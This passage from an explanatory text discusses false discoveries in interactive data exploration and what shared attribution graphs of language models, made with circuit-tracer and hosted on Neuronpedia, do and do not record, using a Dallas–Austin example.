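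Some earlier evidence comes from maps. Ragan and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which Del Rio and da Silva asked scientists to identify and explain imperfections in maps. Most of the scientists who could see how a map was made, and from which sources, completed the tasks, but far fewer succeeded without that information. However, the record covered how the map was produced rather than someone's exploration.

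A history could also make people check less. In the second phase of Zhao and colleagues' study, participants without the timeline and tags knew less about what their partners had done, and in a questionnaire they reported a stronger tendency to double-check earlier discoveries. With so few participants, this only hints that a clear record may lead people to trust a conclusion regardless of whether it is sound.

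A better test would hand over a mixture of sound and unsound conclusions and count both kinds of mistake. Suppose that successors judge 100 of each, first without a history and then with one (the numbers are invented):

| | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Sound conclusions accepted | 60 | 80 |
| Unsound conclusions accepted | 30 | 50 |
| Total mistakes | 40 + 30 = 70 | 20 + 50 = 70 |

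Here the history makes people more trusting but no more accurate. But an experiment that used only sound conclusions would appear to show an improvement from 60% to 80%.

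## When a faithfully replayed finding is still wrong

A conclusion can be unsound even when the analyst was careful and the record is complete. In *Towards Sustainable Insights*, Binnig, De Stefani and colleagues report that sauna-goers in their online survey were more likely to know that Mike Stonebraker, a database researcher, is not a character in *The Simpsons*. They chose the example because it makes no sense. Someone who compares enough answers will find a few such links by chance, and a colleague who repeats the comparison on the same survey data will find them again.

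### Why replay repeats the error

The argument has five steps:

1. An explorer looks at many views and compares each with some idea of what would be interesting.
2. She reports the views that stand out and says little about the rest.
3. Data vary randomly, so some views stand out by chance.
4. Some of what she reports may therefore be chance, and the risk grows with the number of views.
5. A replay on the same data meets the same random variation.

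A perfect replay therefore reproduces a chance pattern as exactly as a real one. The third step matters only if the analyst wants to draw a conclusion beyond her table. Pu and Kay (2018), in *The Garden of Forking Paths in Visualization*, give the example of a house hunter who wants a particular house and doesn't care about houses in general. Similarly, "these 14 districts had at least 25 admissions per 10,000 residents in 2024" is true of the asthma table whatever caused the admissions, but "living near the motorway raises admissions" is a generalisation, and chance can make it look true when it isn't.

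Suppose that each look at pure noise has a 5% chance of showing something that seems real, and that the looks are independent. The chance that n looks produce at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95ⁿ:

| Looks | Chance of at least one false finding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. Real data usually contain some true patterns too, so it also helps to know the false discovery rate, which is the share of reported findings that are false. In *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration*, Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues (2016; not the Zhao who studied handovers) imagine an analyst who tests 100 possible correlations, of which 10 are real. If her test detects 80% of real correlations, she finds 8. She also gets false alarms from 5% of the other 90, or about 4.5, so over a third of her discoveries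 are false.

Zgraggen's (2018) thesis, *Towards Accessible Data Analysis*, describes an invented charity worker called Jean who looks at ten years of donor records. In most years about half of new donors gave again, but in the year the charity sent out USB drives, more did. The records are random numbers. A colleague tests that year on the same data and gets a p-value of 0.028. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05.) Replaying Jean's session would give the same chart and the same p-value. But ten years of random data would include a result this strong about a quarter of the time. Another colleague adjusts for all ten comparisons and gets a p-value of about 0.3.

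### An experiment with known answers

Conclusions drawn from real data are hard to score because the truth is unknown. *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) therefore used generated data in which the real patterns were known. The thesis describes the experiment in detail.

Each of the 28 participants, nearly all undergraduates, got a different table of invented data about shoppers or sleepers, with 300 or 1,000 rows. A program had paired the columns at random and made the two columns in each pair correlate. Columns from different pairs were independent. In the 12-column shopping table, only 6 of the 66 possible pairs were truly related.

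After a tutorial, participants had up to 15 minutes to explore the table with bar charts, heat maps and filters. They were told the data were a small but representative sample and asked to write down "any reliable observations". The researchers recorded the screen, participants' spoken thoughts and their eye movements. Afterwards, each participant watched the recording with an experimenter and explained what they had been comparing at each moment.

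The participants reported 155 usable insights, such as a correlation between two columns or a difference between two groups' averages. The researchers could score about 70% of these directly from the model that had generated the data. For the rest, they generated 100 million more rows from the same model and tested the insights on those rows.

On average, 37.5% of a participant's insights were correct. Most of the errors were positive claims, such as "age and purchase amount are correlated". Of all positive claims, 74% were false, but participants were almost always right when they said there was no relationship.

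The researchers then turned each insight into a statistical test and checked it in three ways:

| Basis for the verdict | Correct verdicts | False share of positive verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own judgement | 38% | 74% |
| Test on the same data, correcting for reported insights only | 92% | 11% |
| Test on fresh data from the same model | 96% | 5% |
| Test on the same data, correcting for unreported comparisons too | 97% | 6% |

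By far the largest improvement came from running any test at all, which suggests that participants' main mistake was ignoring how much small samples vary, even within a single chart. Counting the unreported comparisons reduced false discoveries further, from 11% to 6%, but with 28 people these averages are uncertain. Given how much participants differed, the 11% could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 20%.

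The 74% also depends on how few real patterns the researchers put in the data. Someone who picked pairs of columns from the shopping table at random and called them correlated would be wrong 91% of the time. In *Odds and Insights*, Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) also criticize the study for giving participants no reason to be cautious, since false insights carried no penalty, and for using charts that didn't show uncertainty. They contrast the result with a study by Battle and Heer, in which people answered set questions using Tableau and got at most a quarter wrong.

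In their own experiment, 180 people judged which sales regions were profitable from charts of 20 stores per region, with 12, 16 or 20 charts on the screen. Participants lost 150 points for wrongly calling a region profitable and earned 50 for correctly doing so. People who saw confidence intervals or probability curves made fewer false positives than a strategy of testing each chart separately without correction, while people who saw only the raw data points made more than that strategy. No group kept its false discovery rate down to the 25% that the points were designed to encourage. Participants didn't seem to become stricter when there were more charts, so the better results may reflect general caution more than adjustment for the number of charts.

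### Counting looks from a history

To correct for comparisons that participants made but did not report, Zgraggen had to know how many there were. The recordings and interviews revealed 620, four for every insight participants wrote down. A published result would normally omit these comparisons, but an exploration history could record at least some of them.

The experiment used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to correct for multiple comparisons. An analyst sorts the p-values of all m comparisons from smallest to largest, finds the last position k at which the p-value is at most (k/m) × 0.05, and accepts the findings up to and including that position. If the tests are independent, this keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5%.

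Suppose the asthma analyst's three plots give p-values of 0.40 for income in 2022, 0.62 for income in 2023 and 0.02 for particle levels in 2024. (These numbers are invented.) If the history contains only the particle plot, m is 1 and the result passes, because 0.02 is below 0.05. If it also contains the income plots, m is 3, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0167, and the result fails. If the analyst undid the income plots and the program erased them from the history, the result would therefore pass instead of failing.

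### Spending a budget of false alarms

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has to wait until the analyst has finished, because a later test can change the verdict on an earlier one. Zhao and colleagues wanted a program to give a verdict on each view as it appears and never withdraw it. Their system, AWARE, first has to decide what each view tests. It uses three default rules, which they developed mainly for histograms:

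- A chart of the whole table tests nothing.
- A chart with a filter tests whether the filtered records are distributed differently from the whole table.
- Two charts side by side with opposite filters test whether the two groups differ, which replaces the previous test.

The user can change or delete any of these tests. A gauge beside the charts lists them, with their p-values and the remaining budget.

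The budget comes from a method called alpha-investing. In the version here, the analyst starts with 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Before each test, the program sets a threshold αⱼ. If the p-value is above it, the analyst loses αⱼ / (1 − αⱼ) from her budget. If the p-value is at or below it, the result counts as a discovery and she gains 0.05. When the budget runs out, she should stop. Under the method's assumptions, this keeps a close relative of the false discovery rate at or below 5%:

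E[false discoveries] / (E[all discoveries] + 0.95) ≤ 0.05

The program can divide up the budget in several ways. The simplest way uses the same threshold every time. If it allows for ten failures in a row, the threshold is about 0.0047 and each failure costs 0.00475. Here is the asthma session again, this time with a much stronger result for particles:

| Look | p-value | Verdict | Budget afterwards |
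|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 2022 | 0.40 | No discovery | 0.0428 |
| Income, 2023 | 0.62 | No discovery | 0.0380 |
| Particles, 2024 | 0.003 | Discovery | 0.0880 |

With the earlier p-value of 0.02, the particle plot would have failed by a wide margin. The threshold is stricter than Benjamini–Hochberg's 0.0167 because the program has to decide immediately, before the total number of views is known. Other versions set higher thresholds for early tests, or a lower threshold when a filter leaves few records.

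In simulations with up to 64 tests, all the versions kept the average false discovery rate at about 5% or less. Zhao and colleagues also tried them on 115 hypotheses from real users' exploration of census data, where some versions reached 9%. However, the researchers had no independent way to know which of these hypotheses were true, so they used the results of a strict test on the full dataset instead.

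They considered the simpler option of exploring one half of the data and testing on the other, but this makes real effects harder to detect. In their example, a test on all the data detects a real difference 99% of the time, but requiring the difference to appear in both halves reduces this to 76%. The asthma analyst has only 240 districts to divide. She could instead wait for the 2025 figures, which would show whether her finding was a one-year coincidence. However, if the hospitals near the motorway count repeat visits as new admissions every year, the new figures would contain the same error.

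### Where the count goes wrong

These corrections need a list of comparisons, which a log of actions only roughly provides. Zgraggen needed eye tracking and interviews to find the 620 unreported comparisons. Suppose an analyst makes 20 independent comparisons but the log contains only five, so she requires a p-value of 0.01 (0.05 divided by 5). If she would have reported any of the 20 that met this threshold, her chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, although she believes it is at most 5%. A single view can also hold many comparisons. An analyst might notice a cluster anywhere on a map of 240 districts, but the log would show only one map. *Visual Data Exploration as a Statistical Testing Procedure* (Savvides, Henelius and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes comparisons within a view from comparisons between views.

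The analyst can also count too many comparisons. If she moves the population minimum from 5,000 to 5,100 and then to 5,200, she sees almost the same districts three times. Twenty such views might carry little more risk of a false finding than one, so treating them as 20 independent tests would lead her to dismiss real patterns. Zhao and colleagues assume independent tests and say that dependent ones need further corrections. But tests made during exploration are rarely independent, because analysts filter subsets of subsets and choose each view based on what they saw in the last one.

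A worse problem arises when the selection itself guarantees the result. The asthma analyst's rectangle leaves out districts with low admissions. If she then opens a histogram of admissions for the selected districts, AWARE's second rule would test whether they differ from the whole table. They must differ, because she selected them by their admissions. The program would record a discovery and add 0.05 to her budget, which she could then use on weaker findings.

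The program also has to guess what the analyst was asking. One participant in Zgraggen's experiment wrote "Most purchases/month: 30-35 year olds", and only the interview and eye tracking showed that she had been comparing the shapes of two age distributions. A simple classifier identified the type of test 68% of the time from what participants said aloud when reporting an insight, but people don't mention comparisons they hardly notice making. Zgraggen concedes that keeping track of every implicit comparison may be impossible.

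### Forking paths

Even a complete count of an analyst's looks at the data can understate how many chances there were to find something. Pu and Kay borrow the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken's image of a garden of forking paths, in which an analyst makes choices that depend on the data but seem inevitable afterwards. Suppose the asthma analyst had made only one map. If the dark districts had surrounded the port instead of the motorway, she might have written a caption about shipping. She ran no second test, so there is nothing to add to the count, but she could have found something to publish in several different patterns. Her history would contain only the path she took. A researcher who opens many attribution graphs and publishes the clearest runs the same risk.

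Pu and Kay define the problem broadly as any unaddressed flexibility in an analysis that leads to unreliable conclusions. They argue that correcting p-values is the wrong remedy when an analyst wants to estimate a quantity or predict a future value. They instead propose regularisation, a statistical technique that pulls extreme estimates towards the average, most strongly where there is little data.

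Suppose the average is 20 asthma admissions per 10,000 residents, and a district with n residents gets the weight n / (n + 5,000) for its own rate, with the rest of the weight on the average. The 5,000 is invented for this example. A district with 1,000 residents and a rate of 80 has a weight of one sixth, so the map shows it at 30. A district with 45,000 residents and a rate of 40 has a weight of nine tenths, so it appears at 38. The analyst would no longer need to hide small districts, which removes one choice that a sceptic might question. However, someone still has to choose how strongly to pull the estimates towards the average, preferably using a statistical model and before seeing the map.

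They also suggest showing corrections on the chart itself, because people may ignore a separate gauge. One hypothetical system would correct more strongly for each new variable, so the relationships the analyst looked at first, presumably because she thought them likely, would change least. They acknowledge that such changes could confuse people or make them distrust the program, and they report no experiment testing the proposal. They warn that the field could end up endorsing "p-hacking machines", and want reviewers to be able to reject tools that are meant for generalising but ignore the problem.

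### Exploration as testing, or as something else

Many analysts would object to this bookkeeping. They explore to find ideas worth testing, and a false lead wastes only the time spent checking it, so they would see little sense in having to stop because a budget has run out. The statistician John Tukey, who popularised exploratory data analysis in the 1960s and 1970s, compared the explorer to a detective and the later test to a jury. In a critique that Pu and Kay summarise, Hullman and Heer suggest that an analyst may just be getting familiar with the data.

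This is a good defence of exploring but not of publishing the result untested. Tukey himself called it "destructively foolish" to treat exploratory findings as confirmed. About a quarter of Zgraggen's participants said at some point that they would want to verify an insight statistically, but the asthma analyst published her caption without a test. Readers should therefore consider her history when judging the claim, even if nobody would have wanted to limit how many plots she made.

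Hullman and Gelman (2021), in *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference*, doubt that exploratory and confirmatory analysis can be neatly separated. A pattern is surprising only relative to an expectation, so someone who notices an outlier has already compared the data with a rough model in their head. They liken this to a Bayesian model check, in which a statistician simulates data from a model and looks for differences from the real data. They want software to let analysts state such a model and see its predictions next to the real data.

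For the asthma map, the program could shuffle the admission rates among the districts at random and draw several maps of the result. If many of the shuffled maps have clusters as striking as the one along the motorway, the real cluster could easily be due to chance. But complete shuffling could also make an ordinary cluster look remarkable, because it removes the similarity between neighbouring districts. Neighbours often have similar populations and hospitals, so their rates tend to cluster even without a motorway.

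Other researchers disagreed about how useful the idea is. In *Exploring the Gap between Informal Mental and Formal Statistical Models*, Pfister, Wattenberg and colleagues (2021) found the arguments compelling and thought people probably approach data with a mental model. In *Designing Graphics Requires Useful Experimental Testing Frameworks and Graphics Derived From Empirical Results*, VanderPlas (2021) objected that the framework is hard to test or falsify as presented. Hullman and Gelman themselves accept that there may be no single model that covers everything people do when they explore.

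A model check on the final map would not by itself account for the two income plots, and replaying it would repeat any coincidence in the 2024 data. But a history can also include what the analyst expected before opening a view, which a log of clicks does not capture. If she had written "I expect high rates along the motorway" before drawing the map, her colleague could tell from the timestamps that she had predicted the pattern before seeing it.

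## What a shared attribution graph contains

A researcher who thinks she has found a mechanism inside a language model can share her attribution graph as a link. A colleague who opens it can see the labelled boxes she made and read the passages that activate each feature inside them. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) built *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that generates attribution graphs for models with downloadable weights. They published such a link for the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", using the two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2.

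### From prompt to link

The library's original README, or instructions page, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), describes the controls. Making and sharing a graph takes seven steps:

1. The researcher loads the model with a set of transcoders and enters the prompt. The library takes the most likely next tokens, stopping at ten or once they cover 95% of the probability. It then works backwards to compute the direct effect of each prompt token, active feature and error node on later nodes. This is attribution.
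2. The library prunes the nodes and edges with the least influence.
3. The researcher clicks on nodes in her browser to inspect their strongest connections and the passages that activate them.
4. She pins the nodes that seem to matter by holding Ctrl and clicking, which adds them to a smaller subgraph.
5. She holds G and clicks on nodes to group them into a supernode.
6. She types labels for features and supernodes.
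7. She copies the address from the browser.

The last step works because the interface stores the annotated circuit in the URL, so a program can extract the nodes from a link and use them in an intervention. For example, the node `20_15589_9` is feature 15589 in layer 20, at token position 9. The library's intervention function takes the layer, position, feature and new value, so this node becomes (20, 9, 15589, v). The link doesn't include v, so the researcher has to report it separately for each feature.

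### The Dallas link

The published link contains these parts, plus a second display filter:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `gemma-2-2b` | The model |
| `slug=gemma-fact-dallas-austin` | The name of the stored graph |
| `pruningThreshold=0.6` | How much of the graph to display |
| `pinnedIds=…` | 26 pinned nodes |
| `supernodes=…` | Five labelled groups |

Positions count from a marker at the start of the text, which has position 0, so "capital" is at 4, "state" at 7, "Dallas" at 9 and "is" at 10. The groups are:

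| Label | Features | Token |
|---|---|---|
| capital | 5 | "capital" |
| state | 2 | "state" |
| Texas | 6 | "Dallas" |
| preposition followed by place name | 2 | "is" |
| capital cities / say a capital city | 4 | "is" |

The other seven pinned nodes are three prompt tokens, three ungrouped features and the output token.

The link combines both ways of saving a view, with the annotations in the address and the nodes and weights on a server. Neuronpedia stores each graph as a file on a separate storage service because the files can exceed 100 megabytes. If Neuronpedia deleted the file, a reader would still have the five labels and 26 identifiers but could not see how the nodes were connected.

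The Dallas link also has no labels for individual features. When a reader points at an ungrouped feature, the description comes from the stored file or from Neuronpedia, which uses a language model to write descriptions. These descriptions can change. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, announced a new way of generating them. In Lin's example, the old method described feature 5943 in layer 21 as a mix of locations, political words and code, while the new one describes it as "cities". The Dallas link groups a feature with the same number and layer under "capital cities / say a capital city".

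### The file behind the link

Researchers can also upload graphs made with other software. Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* gives a schema, a formal description of a graph file's required and optional fields. Here is a shortened record for the Dallas graph. The node identifiers and the group's name come from the published link, but the weight, influence, activation, generator version and pruning settings are invented.

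```json
{
  "metadata": {
    "slug": "gemma-fact-dallas-austin",
    "scan": "gemma-2-2b",
    "prompt": "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is",
    "prompt_tokens": ["(start)", "Fact", ":", " The", " capital",
      " of", " the", " state", " containing", " Dallas", " is"],
    "feature_details": {
      "neuronpedia_source_set": "gemmascope-transcoder-16k"
    },
    "info": {
      "generator": { "name": "circuit-tracer", "version": "0.2.0" }
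    },
    "pruning_settings": {
      "node_threshold": 0.8, "edge_threshold": 0.98
    }
  },
  "qParams": {
    "pinnedIds": ["20_15589_9", "16_25_9", "21_5943_10"],
    "supernodes": [
      ["Texas", "20_15589_9", "16_25_9"]
    ],
    "clickedId": "20_15589_9"
  },
  "nodes": [
    {
      "node_id": "20_15589_9",
      "feature": 121843834,
      "layer": "20",
      "ctx_idx": 9,
      "feature_type": "cross layer transcoder",
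      "jsNodeId": "20_15589-0",
      "clerp": "Texas",
      "influence": 0.41,
      "activation": 12.3
    }
  ],
  "links": [
    { "source": "20_15589_9", "target": "21_5943_10", "weight": 3.2 }
  ]
}
```

A real file would also have an entry for `21_5943_10` and every other node. The field `ctx_idx` is the token position, and `clerp` is the node's label. The saved state is in `qParams`, which records the pinned nodes, the supernodes and the last node the researcher clicked.

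| Part | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| `metadata` | Graph name, model, prompt, prompt tokens | Transcoder set; description; creator; creation time; generator's name, version and address; generation settings; pruning settings |
| `qParams` | The part itself, which may be empty | Pinned nodes, supernodes, clicked node, display options |
| `nodes` | Two identifiers, feature number, layer, position, type, label | Influence, activation, attention results |
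| `links` | Source, target, weight | |

A valid file can therefore leave out the transcoders, the software version and the pruning thresholds. Every node must have a label, but the label can be empty. The schema describes the model field, `scan`, as identifying both the model and the transcoders, but Neuronpedia uses it only for the model. The node type doesn't identify the transcoders either, because the schema's only example of a type for features is "cross layer transcoder", and other kinds of transcoder exist.

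### Why a feature number needs a transcoder

A feature's number is just its place in one transcoder's list. Another transcoder trained on the same model has its own list, so feature 5943 in one is unrelated to feature 5943 in the other.

The Dallas link shows how this can mislead a reader. Hanna and colleagues write that they used cross-layer transcoders with 2.5 million features, which is nearly 100,000 for each of the model's 26 layers. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. *Circuit Tracer Transcoders*, by Hanna and Piotrowski, lists a cross-layer set for this model on Neuronpedia with about 98,000 features in its first layer. But the link contains 21 different features, all numbered below 16,000. If feature numbers were spread evenly up to 98,000, the chance of all 21 being that low would be less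 than one in a quadrillion.

The link's feature numbers do fit GemmaScope, an earlier collection that includes per-layer transcoders, each of which imitates a single MLP layer. The GemmaScope set on Neuronpedia has about 16,000 features per layer, including the "cities" feature in Lin's example. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) also states that the Gemma graphs in the library's first release used GemmaScope transcoders. The linked graph almost certainly did too. Hanna and colleagues may still have run their experiment with the larger set, but a reader who loaded that set and entered the link's feature numbers would probably change 21 unrelated features.

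Files that use Neuronpedia's own feature descriptions combine the layer l and the feature's number f into one number:

feature = (l + f)(l + f + 1) / 2 + f

For feature 5943 in layer 21, this gives 5964 × 5965 / 2 + 5943 = 17,793,573. A program can recover the layer and feature number from the result, but not which transcoder the feature belongs to.

Neuronpedia's server software has a similar gap. Its instructions show how to start the server for Gemma 2 with either GemmaScope or the 2.5-million-feature set. A request to change feature 341 in layer 20 specifies the model but not the feature set, so two servers using different sets would accept the same request but change different features.

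### Settings and software versions

"We used the default settings" is not a precise description either. Someone who installs circuit-tracer from PyPI, Python's public package index, gets a fork, which is a copy of the project that someone else maintains. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI gives one default that differs from the original README. Neuronpedia's server instructions include an example request with different values again:

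| Setting | Original README | PyPI page (fork) | Neuronpedia's example request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most output tokens | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Probability they should cover | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Most feature nodes | All | 7,500 | 5,000 |
| Node threshold | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Edge threshold | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

Hanna and colleagues use yet another edge threshold, 0.95, in their paper's sample code. The main project now belongs to Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia. Decode Research's *Releases* covers versions up to 0.5.0, from April 2026, and does not mention a new limit on feature nodes. It is therefore unclear whether the limit of 7,500 began with the fork. The fork's package is also numbered 0.5.0, so a record that lists "circuit-tracer 0.5.0" could refer to either project unless it also includes the generator's address, which is optional.

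The library version can change the graph itself. Before version 0.3.1, released in January 2026, the library ignored the direct linear connection that skip transcoders add from input to output, which made the error nodes too large. This affected some graphs of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Even with the same prompt, model, transcoders and settings, two versions of the library could produce graphs that differed in how much of the computation appeared unexplained.

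Since version 0.4.0, a researcher can also trace what favours one token over another, such as "Austin" over "Dallas", instead of tracing the most likely tokens. The schema has no standard field for this choice, but researchers can add their own entry for it to the generation settings.

### What pruning removes

A shared file normally contains a pruned graph. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues first drop the signs of the edge weights and scale the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the total strength of all direct and indirect paths between nodes is

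B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A node's influence is the strength of its paths to the output tokens, weighted by their probabilities. With a node threshold of 0.8, the library keeps the smallest set of nodes that holds at least 80% of the total influence. It then does the same for the edges between them, with a threshold of 0.98. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read.

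To measure how much a graph explains, they use two scores. The replacement score is the share of influence that can be traced back to the prompt:

replacement = influence of prompt tokens / (influence of prompt tokens + influence of error nodes)

The completeness score gives partial credit. It asks how much of the input to each important node comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes. We can write it as

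completeness = Σ wₜ(1 − eₜ) / Σ wₜ

where the sums run over the features and output tokens, wₜ is the influence of node t (or its probability, if it is an output token), and eₜ is the share of its input that comes from error nodes.

Here is a tiny invented graph for the Dallas prompt, with "Austin" as the only output:

| Target | Input from features and tokens | Input from error nodes |
|---|---|---|
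| "Austin" | 60% from a "Texas" feature, 30% from the token "capital" | 10% |
| "Texas" feature | 80% from the token "Dallas" | 20% |

The token "capital" has an influence of 0.30, and "Dallas" has 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The error nodes have 0.10 and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The replacement score is 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.22) = 0.78. The completeness score is (1 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.6), or about 0.86. It is higher than the replacement score because it counts the "Texas" feature's connection to "Austin" as explained, even though part of the feature's own input is unexplained.

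Ameisen and colleagues' pruning procedure treats error nodes like any other nodes. In this example, "Texas", "Dallas" and "capital" together account for 86% of the total influence, so pruning at 0.8 would remove both error nodes. A reader of the pruned graph couldn't tell that 22% of the influence at its starting points came from errors.

One of their real graphs, for a prompt that the model completes with an acronym, shows the effect of the threshold. They count the removed nodes as errors when they calculate the completeness of a pruned graph.

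| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The choice of transcoder also matters. In graphs tracing the completion of "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", completeness was similar for a cross-layer transcoder (0.80) and per-layer transcoders (0.78), but the replacement score was 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and only 0.37 for the per-layer ones.

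Neuronpedia's schema has no field for either score. A reader can't reliably calculate the original scores from a pruned file, because the calculation uses the missing edges. The researcher could solve this by also sharing the unpruned graph, which circuit-tracer can save in a separate file.

The display can also hide nodes that are in the file. The Dallas link sets the display threshold to 0.6, and a reader can raise it to bring back those nodes, but not any that were removed from the file. The 26 pinned nodes are a further selection, made by hand. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much such selections explain, because the selections often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem. High scores for the full graph therefore don't show that the few labelled boxes account for the answer.

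### What was never in the graph

Even an unpruned graph has gaps. An error node has no inputs, so a reader can see that it affected "Austin" but not what produced it. In an extreme example from Ameisen and colleagues, someone disguises a request for malicious software with misspellings and random capitals. The model refuses, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes, so a reader can't trace how the model recognised the request. Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes often block the important paths in their graphs.

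The graph also omits inactive features, although their being off can matter. Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" features that stay off when the model recognises a name. A graph of only active features can't show why the model answered instead of declining.

Because the method freezes attention, the Dallas graph also can't show why the model attended from "is" back to "Dallas". This may be a small loss here, but for other prompts the missing step can be the one that explains the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues asked a model to choose the year World War II ended from three options, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature active on the correct option, but didn't show how the model had identified that option as correct.

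### Graphs that include attention

Some graphs from 2026 partly fill this gap. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced Neuronpedia support for a method from the research group OpenMOSS in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. The method adds features for attention, called LORSA (low-rank sparse attention) features. The display shows these as triangles and transcoder features as circles.

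Attention depends on how well a query from one token matches a key from an earlier token, so a single cause often can't explain it. For each LORSA feature, the file can list the pairs of nodes that contributed most to the match, as well as the strongest contributors to the query and to the key. In the Dallas example, one pair might be a feature at "is" that calls for a place and a feature at "Dallas" that marks a city.

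Pruning may remove some of these contributors because they have too little influence. The schema's optional `qk_only_nodes` part keeps their descriptions, so readers can see what they are even though they aren't in the graph. Because LORSA features have their own numbering, a file may also need the names of two feature sets, one for the transcoders and one for attention.

Lin and colleagues show the Dallas prompt with attention features, but at the time of the announcement Neuronpedia generated such graphs only for Qwen3-1.7B, so readers can't use them to find out why Gemma attended to "Dallas". The lists include only the top contributors, and the file contains them only if the researcher turned on this kind of tracing.

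### Compared with an exploration history

A graph file records the result of an exploration in far more detail than the asthma screenshot did, but it records few of the steps that led to that result.

| What a sceptical reader might want | Place in Neuronpedia's schema |
|---|---|
| Order of the steps | None; the creation time covers only the graph's generation |
| Nodes opened and passed over | None, apart from the last one clicked |
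| Rejected groupings and earlier labels | None |
| Other prompts tried | None |
| Reasons | An optional description of the whole graph |
| Intervention settings and results | None |
| Exact model version | A model name only |
| Exact transcoder version | An optional name or web address |

The list of pinned nodes may follow the order in which the researcher pinned them, but the schema doesn't require this. Neuronpedia also has buttons for saving and loading subgraphs. A researcher could keep her rejected attempts by saving a subgraph before each regrouping, but she would have to remember to do it, and she would still have to explain the changes somewhere else.

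The Dallas link doesn't give the reasons for two choices. The first is that one group is labeled "preposition followed by place name", although its features are active on "is", which isn't a preposition. The label may fit the passages that activate these features elsewhere. The second is that feature 15589 in layer 20 belongs to the "Texas" group at "Dallas" but to no group at "is". The researchers may have left it out at "is" because their intervention changed "Texas" features only at "Dallas". A reader has to guess this from the paper, though a one-line note on the group would have explained it.

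Intervention results have the same problem. Lin (2025) announced in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that users could change nodes and supernodes directly from the graph page. But the server handles each test as a separate request, and the graph file has no field for the outcome. To repeat a test, a colleague needs to know which features the researcher changed, at which positions and by how much, and whether she kept attention fixed. In Hanna and colleagues' paper, even the prompt is uncertain. The graph is for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", but the chart of results below it is headed "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". If the results were stored with the graph, a reader could tell whether this was a second experiment or a mislabelled chart.

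The prompts that a researcher tried and dropped may matter most, and a shared graph doesn't record them. Each graph covers a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues compare it to a trace of one run of a program rather than the general algorithm. If a researcher made graphs for ten states and shared only the clearest, the one for Texas, the file would look the same as if she had tried no others.

The schema doesn't forbid extra fields, so a developer could add a history tree, notes on individual steps and a list of tests to the same file. The interface would first have to record them, as Trrack does for other web-based displays.

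## Whether annotators group and name features alike

A list of 500 numbered features becomes a claim that others can agree or disagree with only when someone groups and names the features. For example, the claim that a model computed "Texas" as a step between "Dallas" and "Austin" depends on someone grouping several features into a supernode and labeling it "Texas". If a second researcher would have grouped the features in the same graph differently, part of the explanation comes from the annotator rather than the model.

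Annotators can easily group and name the same features differently. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku processes the Dallas prompt. One of the Texas-related features they found responds to text about law and government in Texas, but they considered its legal side irrelevant to this prompt. Another annotator might give that feature its own box or leave it out. Someone who preferred broad groups might merge Texas with Oklahoma and Louisiana into "southern states", which would make it look as if the model had only narrowed the answer down to a region. Lindsey and colleagues call their diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". They chose their groups and labels before measuring the effects of interventions, so at least those results could not influence the boxes.

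Patel and colleagues take their estimate of one to two researcher-hours per graph from Lindsey and colleagues, who write that a trained eye can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and that the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours. They add that checking the picture can take longer, so the estimate doesn't cover a finished annotation. They also got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. At one to two hours per graph, an expert would need 100 to 200 hours to annotate 100 graphs, and a second expert would need the same again to show whether the two agreed.

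### Asking a language model to sort descriptions

Patel and colleagues give the job to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini:

1. For each feature in the pruned graph, the model reads five passages that activate the feature, along with the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses. It writes a short description.
2. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, the original prompt and the three most likely next tokens. It sorts the features into named groups or leaves them ungrouped.
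3. It reads the remaining descriptions in batches of 50. It adds each feature to an existing group, leaves it out or, rarely, starts a new group.
4. It reviews the result, merging equivalent groups, dropping irrelevant ones and moving misplaced features.

This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585.

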